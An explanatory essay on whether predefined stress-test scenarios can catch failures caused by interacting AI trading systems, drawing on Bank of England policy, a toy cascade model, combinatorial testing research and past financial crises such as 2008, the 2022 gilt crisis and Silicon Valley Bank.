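# Can scenario-based stress tests anticipate failures that arise from interacting AI systems?

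## What a stress test does, and what it means for a failure to arise from interaction

A stress test assesses whether a firm or a whole system would withstand a severe hypothetical shock. Bank regulators have developed the method furthest. They imagine a shock such as a deep recession or a jump in energy prices, estimate what each bank would lose, and check whether it could absorb the loss and keep lending. The shock usually follows a predefined scenario, which does not change in response to what the banks do.

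A fixed path is a minor limitation when the danger comes mainly from outside, as it mostly does in a recession, but a bigger one when the danger lies in how the participants respond. Companies are starting to deploy AI systems that deal with other companies' AI systems. Some failures could then come from many systems reacting to one another, even though each does what its makers intended. People disagree about whether scenarios written in advance can reveal such failures, and most of the evidence comes from finance, where stress testing is most developed.

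### From a shock to a verdict

A conventional bank stress test has four steps. The testers choose a shock. They specify how it unfolds over time, including how far output falls, how high unemployment and interest rates go, and what happens to house prices. They compute each bank's losses in that scenario. Then they compare the losses with the bank's buffers, chiefly its capital, which is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Suppose a bank has made £100 billion of loans and holds £8 billion of capital. If 5% of the loans become worthless, the bank loses £5 billion and has £3 billion of capital left. A regulator who wants it to have at least £4 billion would tell it to raise more.

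Regulators keep using stress test results after the test ends. In 2025 the Bank of England tested UK banks against a severe global supply shock with a sharp rise in energy and commodity prices. By March 2026, war in the Middle East had nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed oil more than 60% above its pre-war price. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors UK financial stability, compared this shock with the 2025 scenario. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), energy and market prices had not yet moved as far as in the scenario, and the committee took the test results as support for its view that banks could keep lending. It kept the extra capital buffer, which it can raise or lower as risks change, at 2%.

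Such a test computes first-round losses, which follow directly from the shock. Second-round effects come from how firms respond. A fund that has borrowed to buy bonds may have to sell some when their price falls. Its sales push the price down further, which can force other funds to sell too. This cycle of forced selling and falling prices is called a fire sale. It is an example of feedback, in which participants' reactions change the conditions they then react to.

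The same war produced a mild second-round effect. Some hedge funds had borrowed to hold similar positions in UK government bonds, and after the fighting began, hedge funds cut this kind of borrowing by 21%, or £19 billion. The yield on two-year UK government bonds, which rises when their price falls, went up by one percentage point, compared with 0.61 points in the US and 0.72 in Germany. The Bank of England judged that the funds' cutbacks had amplified the rise, though the market coped. A stress test that fixed the path of yields beforehand could not have generated this extra rise, so the testers would have had to add it as an assumption.

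### Interaction failures and common-cause failures

An interaction failure arises when systems react to one another, even though each works as designed when tested alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, uses the related term "emergent behaviour" for behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. AI agents are AI systems that plan, act, observe the result and repeat. Failures among them "do not decompose across individual agents", according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. Preventing such failures therefore requires examining the whole system as well as each agent.

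AI systems can interact without exchanging messages. Darius and colleagues separate direct interaction, such as communication, from indirect interaction, in which components react to changes in a shared environment. In a market, that environment is the price. When a program sells, it lowers the price by an amount traders call its price impact. Any other program that tracks the price may then respond, even if the firms running the programs don't know about each other.

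In a common-cause failure, by contrast, many systems fail together because they share a fault, an input or a supplier, whether or not they react to one another. Reid and colleagues point out that when firms run many copies of an agent from one specification, the same flaw appears in all of them. An outage at a shared supplier has the same structure. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that in the authorities' survey of financial firms, the top three providers had a share of almost 75% for cloud services, 45% for AI models and about 30% for data (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The Bank tests for this danger by assuming that one such service goes down and asking how firms would recover. A predefined scenario suits this test well because the outage does not depend on what the firms do, and each firm can largely assess its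 own recovery separately.

Herding, in which participants act alike, can arise from interaction, as when traders copy one another, or from a common input, as when they read the same signal in the same way. Real events also combine interaction with other causes. Many of the failures in Reid and colleagues' catalogue begin with one agent's error that other agents pass on or enlarge, so tests of single systems are still useful.

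Hall described two ways in which AI trading could go wrong. First, a firm may adopt a model with a hidden flaw that appears when conditions change. The firm can look for such a flaw by examining the model. Second, the models may work so well that most of the market comes to rely on one kind, until a shock makes them all exit their positions at once. Hall compared this second case to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. He said its model "did not become wrong"; the fund had taken far too much risk. Examining one model would not show how many others resemble it. Hall told the Treasury Committee that the authorities would instead have to monitor the market's diversity, and that they would find this hard.

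### Ten trading programs

A toy market shows what the distinction means for a tester. Ten firms each run one trading program, which sells its whole holding when the price falls to a set limit. The limit is 98 for the first program, 97 for the next, and so on down to 89. The price starts at 100, and each sale lowers it by 1.

If bad news lowers the price by 1.9, to 98.1, no program sells. If it lowers the price by 2, the program with a limit of 98 sells, which lowers the price to 97 and triggers the next program. The sales continue until the last program sells at 89 and the price ends at 88. A shock about 5% larger has caused a fall more than six times as large, although no program malfunctioned. If a tester tries each program alone against the shock of 2, nine do nothing and one makes a single sale. Adding that sale to the shock gives a fall of 3, but the price falls by 12 when all the programs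 run together.

| What the tester does | Programs that sell | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a shock of 1.9 and lets the programs react | 0 | 98.1 |
| Applies a shock of 2 and lets the programs react | 10 | 88 |
| Fixes the price at 98 | 1 | 98, by assumption |
| Fixes the price at 88 | 10 | 88, by assumption |

A tester who fixes the price at 98 finds one seller and has no reason to worry. Fixing it at 88 would give the right loss but not its cause, because the scenario would count the whole fall of 12 as an external shock, when the programs themselves caused 10 of it.

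The gap shows up when someone looks for a remedy. If one program's limit were 93 instead of 94, the cascade after a shock of 2 would stop at 94, halving the fall. In a test that fixes the price at 88, the same change has no visible effect because all ten programs still sell. The tester would probably recommend bigger buffers for every program, which might work, and would miss the smaller repair.

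Now suppose that all ten firms had bought the same program from one supplier, with a limit of 98. A shock of 2 would again end with the price at 88. This time a simple scenario would be enough to expose the loss, because a tester who fixed the price at 98 would see all ten firms sell and would only need to work out how far ten sales at once would move the price.

### How far feedback enlarges a shock

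The toy market is all or nothing because its limits form an unbroken row. In a market with many sellers of different sizes, feedback may enlarge a shock and then fade, and a short formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose that each 1% fall in the price provokes selling that lowers it by a further k%. A shock of s% then leads to a further fall of ks%, which leads to one of k²s%, and so on. For falls small enough that percentages can simply be added, the total is

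s + ks + k²s + … = s / (1 − k), provided that k is below 1.

The total fall is 1.25 times the shock when k = 0.2 and 5 times the shock when k = 0.8. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit because each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, and the fall ends only when the sellers run out or outside buyers arrive. In the toy market, k is zero until the price reaches 98, then effectively 1 until the tenth program has sold.

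Under the formula, reinforcing feedback dies out if k is below 1, so the size of k matters as much to a tester as its direction. Darius and colleagues instead class feedback that only reinforces itself as unstable, and give a nuclear chain reaction as their example.

The multiple is hardest to estimate when it is large and does the most damage, because it is then more sensitive to k. Raising k from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts the multiple only from 1.25 to about 1.43, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiple from 5 to 10. k also changes with how much participants have borrowed, how alike their rules are and how many buyers remain. It can jump at a threshold, as it does at 98, so a calm result in a mild test may not predict the result of a slightly harsher one. Hall gave the Treasury Committee a historical example of such a jump. Before 2008, securities built from American mortgages earned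 high ratings because defaults in different places seemed nearly unrelated. Then borrowers across the country got into trouble at once, and the correlation between defaults went from very low to very high. Hall said the heaviest losers had mispriced the correlation and had not realised how much depended on it.

### Prediction or resilience

Critics of predefined scenarios argue that the scenario must contain the failure it is supposed to reveal. Testers who fix the price at 98 rule the cascade out, and it is hard to see why they would choose 88 instead unless they already suspected a cascade or happened to pick a very harsh number. Hall nearly conceded this. When an MP asked whether he had done any contingency planning for an AI-driven crash, he said the Bank had run a market-wide stress test that was not about AI, and could apply an AI scenario to that kind of test as the risks evolved and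 "we are able to think of a scenario".

Defenders reply that the purpose of stress tests is to build resilience to large losses from any cause, and a bank that can survive a given loss can survive it whether or not anyone foresaw its source. Hall told the same MPs that the committee aims to build resilience and that his scenarios were to some extent thought experiments, which help the authorities to plan. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, made a similar point about operational failures, saying that disruptive events will happen and that much of the work lies in responding to them and recovering. The committee applied the same reasoning when it used the 2025 test in March 2026. The Bank did not need to have predicted the war, because the scenario had been harsher than the event up to then.

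Besides absorbing losses, larger buffers may reduce k, because a fund with spare cash does not have to sell when prices fall. The effect is similar to moving one limit in the toy market, which stops the cascade. The committee used this argument in March 2026 when it urged firms to prepare for sudden price moves and a breakdown in historical correlations, so that their own behaviour would be less likely to amplify a shock. Liability-driven investment funds, through which pension schemes hold government bonds partly with borrowed money, provided some evidence for it. They had been at the centre of a crisis in the UK bond market in 2022, but the Bank of England found that they stayed resilient in 2026, with help from the liquidity buffers that regulators now require. Regulators introduced those requirements after the crisis, however, so the episode is stronger evidence that buffers help than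 that anyone can set them in advance.

The disagreement is about whether testers can choose a large enough loss without knowing how it would arise. They probably can where feedback is weak, because doubling the shock covers every k up to 0.5. But if k might approach 1, no multiple is safely large, and the defenders need another way to learn how participants react. They also have to say what should be resilient. Hall named three places where systemic risk could build up: large institutions, markets such as the one for UK government bonds, and services such as payments. Bank capital protects the institutions, but a market in which every program has sold and nobody is buying can stop working even while every bank in it remains solvent.

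### The call for AI stress tests in Britain

The Treasury Committee, the group of British MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. In it, the committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of financial firms, to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might drive.

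Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied for the Bank on 1 April. Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable tools for understanding AI. She rejected the "wait and see" charge, as did the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). She wrote that the Bank was using scenario analysis to work out the range of plausible outcomes that AI might bring for the economy and core financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover that range. Those tests include system-wide exercises in which firms report how they would respond. The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. She also described separate work with counterparts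 abroad to develop simulation methods, which aimed to learn under what conditions AI trading agents might herd and so amplify a stress. That work could also explore how to design the agents' objectives to take account of public policy.

Only one danger on Breeden's list consists of agents' reactions, and the Bank proposed to study it by letting simulated agents react rather than by specifying a path for prices. Breeden gave no reason for keeping the simulation separate from the scenarios, and one adverb is too little evidence that she was conceding the critics' point.

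At that time the Bank did not think the danger was present. In March the Financial Policy Committee had found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core lending or trading decisions, partly because firms thought such systems were too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. By June Breeden was warning that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). On 26 November the committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had further illustrated the difficulty of controlling both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics". It had also examined what could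 happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The tests the Bank has scheduled so far deal mostly with other dangers. Its 2027 operational resilience test will include threats from the most advanced AI models but will focus on cyber incidents and service disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The system-wide exercise now under way concerns private markets, and the AI element in its scenario is a fall in AI valuations together with a setback to the technology's development. Turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the next such exercise, but the Bank had not yet chosen a subject, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg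 report from October.

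## How many scenarios it would take to cover the interactions of many systems

If the Bank of England did choose AI-driven turmoil for its next system-wide exercise, someone would have to write the scenarios and decide how many were enough. If each of twenty trading systems can respond to events in five ways (buy, sell, hold, cancel its orders or shut down), together they can respond in 5^20 ways, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A simulator that tested one combination every second would need about three million years to test them all.

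That figure assumes that all twenty systems act at once. If they act one after another, each joint state can unfold in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. Each added system also multiplies the number of joint states by five, a kind of growth that mathematicians call combinatorial explosion. A few dozen written scenarios would cover only a tiny fraction of these states, but software testers have good reasons to doubt that a tester must see every joint state to find every failure.

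### Covering every pair

Their reply is combinatorial testing, which assumes that most failures depend on only a few settings. If a market seizes up whenever system 3 sells while system 11 cancels its orders, any test that combines those two behaviours will expose the failure, whatever the other eighteen systems do. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and each pair can behave in 25 ways, which makes 4,750 combinations. Each test contains 190 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every such combination at least once.

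A tester can build by hand a set of tests that covers every pair of behaviours among twenty systems with five possible behaviours each. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a construction from 1938 that covers every pair of values among six five-valued factors in exactly 25 tests. To extend it to twenty systems, the tester places them in a grid of six rows and six columns and leaves the spare cells empty. The first 25 tests treat each row as a single factor, so all the systems in a row behave alike. The next 25 do the same with the columns. Any two systems are in different rows or different columns, so at least one set of 25 tests includes all 25 of their joint behaviours. These fifty tests would also cover every pair among 36 systems, which have about 1.5 × 10^25 joint states.

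Covering every combination of four systems' behaviours takes at least 5^4 = 625 tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least 5^6 = 15,625. Real arrays need more tests than this minimum, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of systems. *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing* (Grömping, 2025) gives an example with 1,051 factors of three values each, in which 1,051 tests cover every combination of four. Banks' staff could not take part in a thousand exercises, but a computer can run a thousand simulations, provided that the tester has an automatic way to tell a failure from a justified fall in price.

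### How many factors real faults needed

Whether such arrays find most failures depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. In 1999, researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, began going through reports of real software failures and counting the conditions that had to hold at once. If a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

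Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large distributed system that NASA was building to manage scientific data. They compared these with earlier counts from medical device recalls and from the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, added two more data sets. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that a given number of factors could trigger.

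| Software examined | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 4 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 6 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 6 |
| NASA distributed system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 4 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted faults) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 5 |

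In a separate count of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a service unavailable, none needed more than three factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the general rule that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but warns that tests based on this rule are not guaranteed to find every defect. If the rule held for markets, a tester could find nearly all the failures of twenty systems with tens or hundreds of thousands of simulated runs, which would take a lot of computing but far less than three million years.

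### Whether the finding carries over to markets

NIST also uses the term "interaction failures", but for failures that occur when several input values combine to make one program go wrong. The definition does not require systems to react to one another. The NASA system comes closest to a market because it had many subsystems, but one organisation built it to work as a whole.

The records may also over-represent simple failures. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and those left out probably included failures that nobody managed to reproduce. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method might work less well for real-time software and other programs in which the sequence of events matters. They mentioned the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes.

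A more basic doubt is that the low numbers may reflect how people write programs. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues suggests that faults often sit behind branches in the code, such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", and that programmers rarely write branches with many conditions. Among 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 99% involved four or fewer. If that explanation is right, there is little reason to expect similarly low numbers in a market. No programmer writes the condition that sets off a fire sale, and any number of sellers may contribute to it because the price responds to their combined sales.

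In the toy market of ten programs, a failure can depend on ten factors at once. Suppose each firm can set its program's limit either at the value given earlier or one lower. After a shock of 2, all ten programs sell only if no firm lowers its limit, because a single lowered limit breaks the chain. The full collapse is therefore one combination out of 1,024. The 2010 guide includes an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of ten two-valued settings. If the tester randomly matched each program's two limits to the array's two values, those 13 tests would have about a 1.3% chance of including the full collapse.

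The tester would still learn something from these tests. In at least one, the first three programs would all have their original limits, and the price would drop to 95 or below. A tester who recorded how far the price fell, and not just whether the market passed, could see it fall further as more links of the chain were in place. Automated search uses partial signs like this to look for failures without enumerating cases. Failures that show no partial signs are hard for either method to find.

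Useful coverage of event order takes far fewer than 20! tests. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, 22 tests are enough to put any three of twenty events in every possible order, and 134 are enough for any four. NIST's reviews of failure reports found that failures usually depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not on whether it came immediately before. But each event happens only once in these tests, whereas a trading system may sell, check the price and sell again.

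*Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) deals with systems whose response depends on earlier events. In one example, six tests cover every pair of settings in a simple model of a file system, but the fault appears only when a user fills a file and then tries to write at its end. The six tests miss the fault in their original order but expose it when the third and fourth are swapped. The remedy is to run several covering arrays one after another. Three of the fifty-test arrays in a row, or 150 steps, would contain all of the roughly 10^11 possible sequences of three pairwise combinations.

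This is a large saving, and it answers much of the objection about order. But the guarantee allows other steps in between. In a market, those steps move prices and use up cash, so the third combination may no longer do any harm by the time it arrives.

Delays increase the number of tests needed. If each of the five behaviours can follow after any of ten delays, a system has 50 possible responses, and the minimum for covering all pairs rises from 25 tests to 2,500. Randomness is more manageable. Darius and colleagues distinguish deterministic agents from probabilistic ones, whose actions nobody can predict. If a pair of behaviours causes a failure only one time in ten, a tester who repeats each test 29 times has a 95% chance of seeing it, which means 1,450 runs for fifty tests. Learning is a worse problem because a covering array needs a fixed list of behaviours. A system that learns during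 the tests may respond differently the second time, or do something that was never on the list.

Another difficulty is that software testers choose a program's inputs, whereas buying and selling are a trading system's responses. To make system 3 sell on cue, a tester would have to override it, which removes the feedback much as fixing the price does. It would make more sense to vary what firms choose, such as the model, the amount of borrowing and the source of data, and then let the systems react. The 2010 guide calls this configuration testing and gives the example of an application that must run on 72 platforms, where ten tests cover every pair of components. This is probably the best use of covering arrays for interaction failures, because they spread the starting conditions widely while the simulation generates the reactions.

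### What 3,000 clean runs prove

A tester can also draw conditions at random and count failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%, or one run in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of batches of 3,000 runs would include at least one failure.

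The formula does not include the number of systems, so the bound is the same for twenty systems as for twenty thousand. Random sampling therefore avoids the combinatorial explosion, but ruling out rare failures still takes many runs. If each run represents one trading day and a year has 250 of them, 3,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure every four years. Lowering the bound to one failure a century would take 75,000 clean runs.

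The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the runs. Suppose a market fails on any day when at least twelve of its twenty systems sell, and the tester picks each system's behaviour independently from the five, with equal chances. Twelve or more will then sell in about one run in 10,000, and a batch of 3,000 runs will contain no failures roughly three times in four. The bound of 0.1% is correct for these runs. But real trading systems read the same news. If the news leads at least twelve of them to sell on one day in 100, the market's failure rate is ten times the bound, and more runs of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

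The runs may also not be independent. A tester might generate 3,000 runs by making 100 small variations on each of 30 price histories. If the variations hardly affect the outcome, the evidence is worth little more than 30 runs, and the bound is about 10%. The formula does not apply to covering arrays, because the tester chooses those tests instead of drawing them at random. If a covering array for pairs has fifty tests and a deterministic system passes them all, no pair of the tested settings is enough by itself to cause a failure. Both results describe the simulation, which may not resemble the market closely enough for them to hold there.

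### When full coverage becomes possible

The structure of some markets makes the count much smaller. If the twenty systems are interchangeable copies of one model, the outcome depends on how many of them sell, not which ones. The number of joint states then falls from 9.5 × 10^13 to 10,626, and a computer can try them all.

| Twenty systems | Behaviours for each | Joint states |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 5 | 9.5 × 10^13 |
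| Four models, five copies of each | 5 | 252 million |
| All different | 2 | 1.05 million |
| Copies of one model | 5 | 10,626 |
| Four models, five copies of each | 2 | 1,296 |

It helps even more if the systems interact through a single, well-understood channel. In the toy market, each program reacts only to the current price. A tester could try each of the ten programs alone at each of the ten prices from 98 down to 89. After these 100 tests, the tester would know when every program sells and could work out the cascade on paper without running two programs together. Testing each program only against the initial shock missed the cascade. Testing at every price works only if the programs have no memory of earlier prices and the tester knows how much each sale lowers the price.

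A market with few distinct models is easier to test but more exposed to common-cause failures and herding. Limits on what agents may do, such as a cap on order size, also reduce the number of cases to test, without making the agents more alike.

Copies of one model also stop being interchangeable once they have different instructions or hold positions of different sizes. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have no short list of behaviours. A tester also needs to know who is taking part. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can list its own agents and their settings, but on the open internet an agent may deal with counterparties its owner has never heard of, so nobody can say how many factors a covering array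 would need.

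## What predefined scenarios have caught and missed

Bank regulators write one or two severe scenarios a year instead of trying to cover every combination of events. They expect a bank that can survive those scenarios to survive most other shocks of similar size. The record of these tests includes several clear failures and some successes that are harder to interpret.

### The all-clear before 2008

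On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. Within two months, the country's three largest banks had collapsed. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) write in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* that authorities and banks around the world had been reaching the same conclusion about their own systems. The three economists knew of no system-wide stress test before the crisis that had identified the growing weaknesses.

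Part of the trouble was that testers, who wanted shocks that were severe yet plausible, usually judged plausibility by history. Before the crisis, banks had generally paid 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more than a near-riskless benchmark to borrow from one another. During the crisis, the gap went above 3 points. A tester who proposed such a gap in 2006 would have struggled to be taken seriously. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed state help to survive, later told its shareholders that its tests had relied entirely on historical data, which contained no severe fall in US housing.

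Borio and colleagues put more of the blame on the models. Most stopped at first-round losses, and the rest included only weak feedback. Losses in the models also grew roughly in proportion to the shock, so a tester needed an enormous shock to produce any damage. But across 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the trouble generally began before output had fallen much. The three economists conclude that an unstable financial system is one that a shock of normal size can break, and the toy market of ten programs is unstable in the same way.

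*Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) compared simple stress tests with a large sample of past banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, the vast majority of scenarios based on historical data were milder than the events that followed. The sample contains only crises, so it cannot show how often a similar test gave a correct all-clear.

Borio and colleagues recommend making scenarios much harsher, even at some cost to plausibility, but one of their own examples shows that severity alone may not be enough. Before the crisis, banks often tested securities backed by loans as if they were corporate bonds with the same credit rating. The economists repeated this test with a start date of February 2007, assuming the highest default rates ever recorded for corporate bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as large as in the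 worst year since 1990. For every rating below AAA, real prices still fell much further than in the test. Even an extreme scenario for corporate bonds understated the fall because these securities did not behave like corporate bonds.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

From the third quarter of 2002, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), a US regulator, used a stress test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans by mid-2008. They had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of falling house prices and large moves in interest rates. Both companies reported more than enough in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

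*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its default model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it while the stress-test rule was in force. The law required OFHEO to publish every detail of the test, which made changes slow and showed the two companies exactly what they had to pass. Meanwhile, the pattern of defaults changed. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times the old model's forecast, even when the model was given the true path of house prices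 and interest rates.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO had copied the path of house prices in one southern region of the US from 1984 to 1993. Prices there rose 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak, whereas national prices fell almost 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues corrected the model and the scenario separately and then together. The table shows when the estimated capital need first exceeded the legal minimum for guaranteed loans, which was 0.45% of their value.

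| Model of defaults | With OFHEO's house-price scenario | With the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter, with extra data on borrowers and local conditions | Late 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have shown a shortage of capital only in the quarter in which the companies failed. Either correction alone would have given less than a year's warning, but both together would have given two years. The corrected test showed the shortage even though it contained no feedback. It took the fall in house prices as given, much like the tester who fixes the price at 88 in the toy market.

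An earlier warning would also have required testing future loans. OFHEO tested only the loans already on the companies' books, but more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the corrected test implied that the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Acting on a warning in 2006 or 2007 could also have deepened the fall in the housing market, because the companies would probably have had to lend less or charge more.

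### The gilt crisis of September 2022

Feedback caused much more of the damage in the UK bond market in 2022. Suppose a liability-driven investment fund holds £200 million of UK government bonds, or gilts, and borrowed £100 million to buy them. If gilts lose 20% of their value, the fund's holding falls to £160 million and its own money falls from £100 million to £60 million. Its leverage, here the ratio of its assets to its own money, rises from 2 to about 2.7. To bring the ratio back to 2, the fund must either obtain £20 million from the pension schemes that invest in it or sell £40 million of gilts, a quarter of what it holds.

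On 23 September 2022 the British government announced a large fiscal expansion, and 30-year gilt yields rose by 1.3 percentage points in a few days (Breeden, 2022, *Risks from leverage*). *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) uses transaction records to track the funds' response. Their leverage rose from below 2 at the start of the month to 2.8, and they sold gilts with a face value of £25.3 billion. The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September to stop the spiral, and bought £19.3 billion over 13 days.

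Pinter and colleagues separated the effect of the selling from that of the budget by comparing gilts of nearly the same maturity within the same hour. The budget should have affected such gilts about equally, so forced selling was the likely reason if the ones the funds had held most of fell further. They estimate that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilts. The extra discount had disappeared by the end of October, which fits a fire sale better than funds selling on bad news that others didn't have. If selling caused half of the fall, the total fall was twice the size of the shock, so k in the earlier formula was 0.5. It may have been higher, because the Bank's purchases cut the selling short.

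The Bank's regular stress test could not have caught this, because it covered banks and not these funds. But Breeden said the Bank had already run a stress simulation of the funds' leverage and liquidity in 2018 and followed it up with other regulators. The funds kept cash buffers for a rise in yields, but the speed of this rise overwhelmed them. In pooled funds, which each serve many pension schemes, investors typically had a week or two to send more money, and their trustees often had to approve the transfer first. Pooled funds made up only 10–15% of the sector, yet Breeden said the market could not have absorbed their sales even in normal conditions.

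Potential buyers also held back. Pinter and colleagues found signs that hedge funds, which had profited from the rise in yields, delayed buying to get the lowest price. A scenario specifying how far yields would rise could have shown how much cash the selling funds would need. To foresee the fire sale, a tester would also have had to ask how soon the cash could arrive, who would buy in the meantime and at what price. The Bank later asked firms questions like these in its first system-wide exercise.

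### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Between March 2022 and February 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4.5%. Its severe stress scenarios for 2022 and 2023 instead assumed a deep recession with short-term rates near zero and lower long-term rates. This was a reasonable way to test for bad loans, since recessions usually bring lower rates, but the bank's bonds would have gained value in such a scenario.

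The bank never took the official test. It had grown quickly, and under rules that regulators relaxed in 2019, its first test would have been in 2024. Even a test with rising interest rates might have missed the problem, because the rules let a bank of its size exclude unrealised losses on its bonds from its capital calculation. At the end of 2022, these losses were about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

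Feedback caused the bank's final collapse. On 8 March it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to take out another $100 billion the day after. Most were companies with deposits far above the insurance limit, and many had the same investors, who were urging them to withdraw their money. No official scenario included a run that fast.

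Still, a tester could have seen the weakness without modelling the run. A test that included the bank, raised interest rates and valued its bonds at market prices would have shown that it had little capital left. The bank was exempt from the existing test, and would probably have passed under that test's scenario even if it had been included. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also failed for reasons that a better conventional test could have shown. Of these three later misses, the gilt crisis is the strongest evidence that a fixed scenario can fail because participants react to one another.

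### Protection against causes nobody named

The best-known success is the test US authorities began in February 2009, during the financial crisis. They tested the 19 largest American banking groups against a deeper recession than forecasters expected. In May they told ten of the groups to raise a total of about $75 billion, and by November nine of the ten had raised enough. Frame and colleagues note that observers widely regarded the test as credible, and that the Treasury's readiness to supply capital to any group that could not raise it privately was critical to this success. The scenario was not especially harsh. It assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%.

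Borio and colleagues argue that stress tests work better at such times because the weak points are already visible. The 2009 test is therefore poor evidence that scenarios can reveal hidden dangers. But it does show that a test can get banks to raise capital, which can absorb losses whatever their cause.

The 2020 pandemic was a better trial of that idea. The Federal Reserve's scenario for that year, published in February, did not mention a pandemic and had unemployment peaking at 10%. By April unemployment was close to 15%. No large American bank failed, and as a group the large banks ended the year with higher capital ratios than they had started with. The stress tests deserve only part of the credit, because tougher international rules had also raised bank capital. Governments also absorbed much of the loss by supporting households and companies that might otherwise have defaulted, while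 the Federal Reserve limited dividends and share buybacks to keep capital in the banks. The episode is consistent with the case for large buffers, but the banks never faced the full losses that such a deep fall in employment could have caused.

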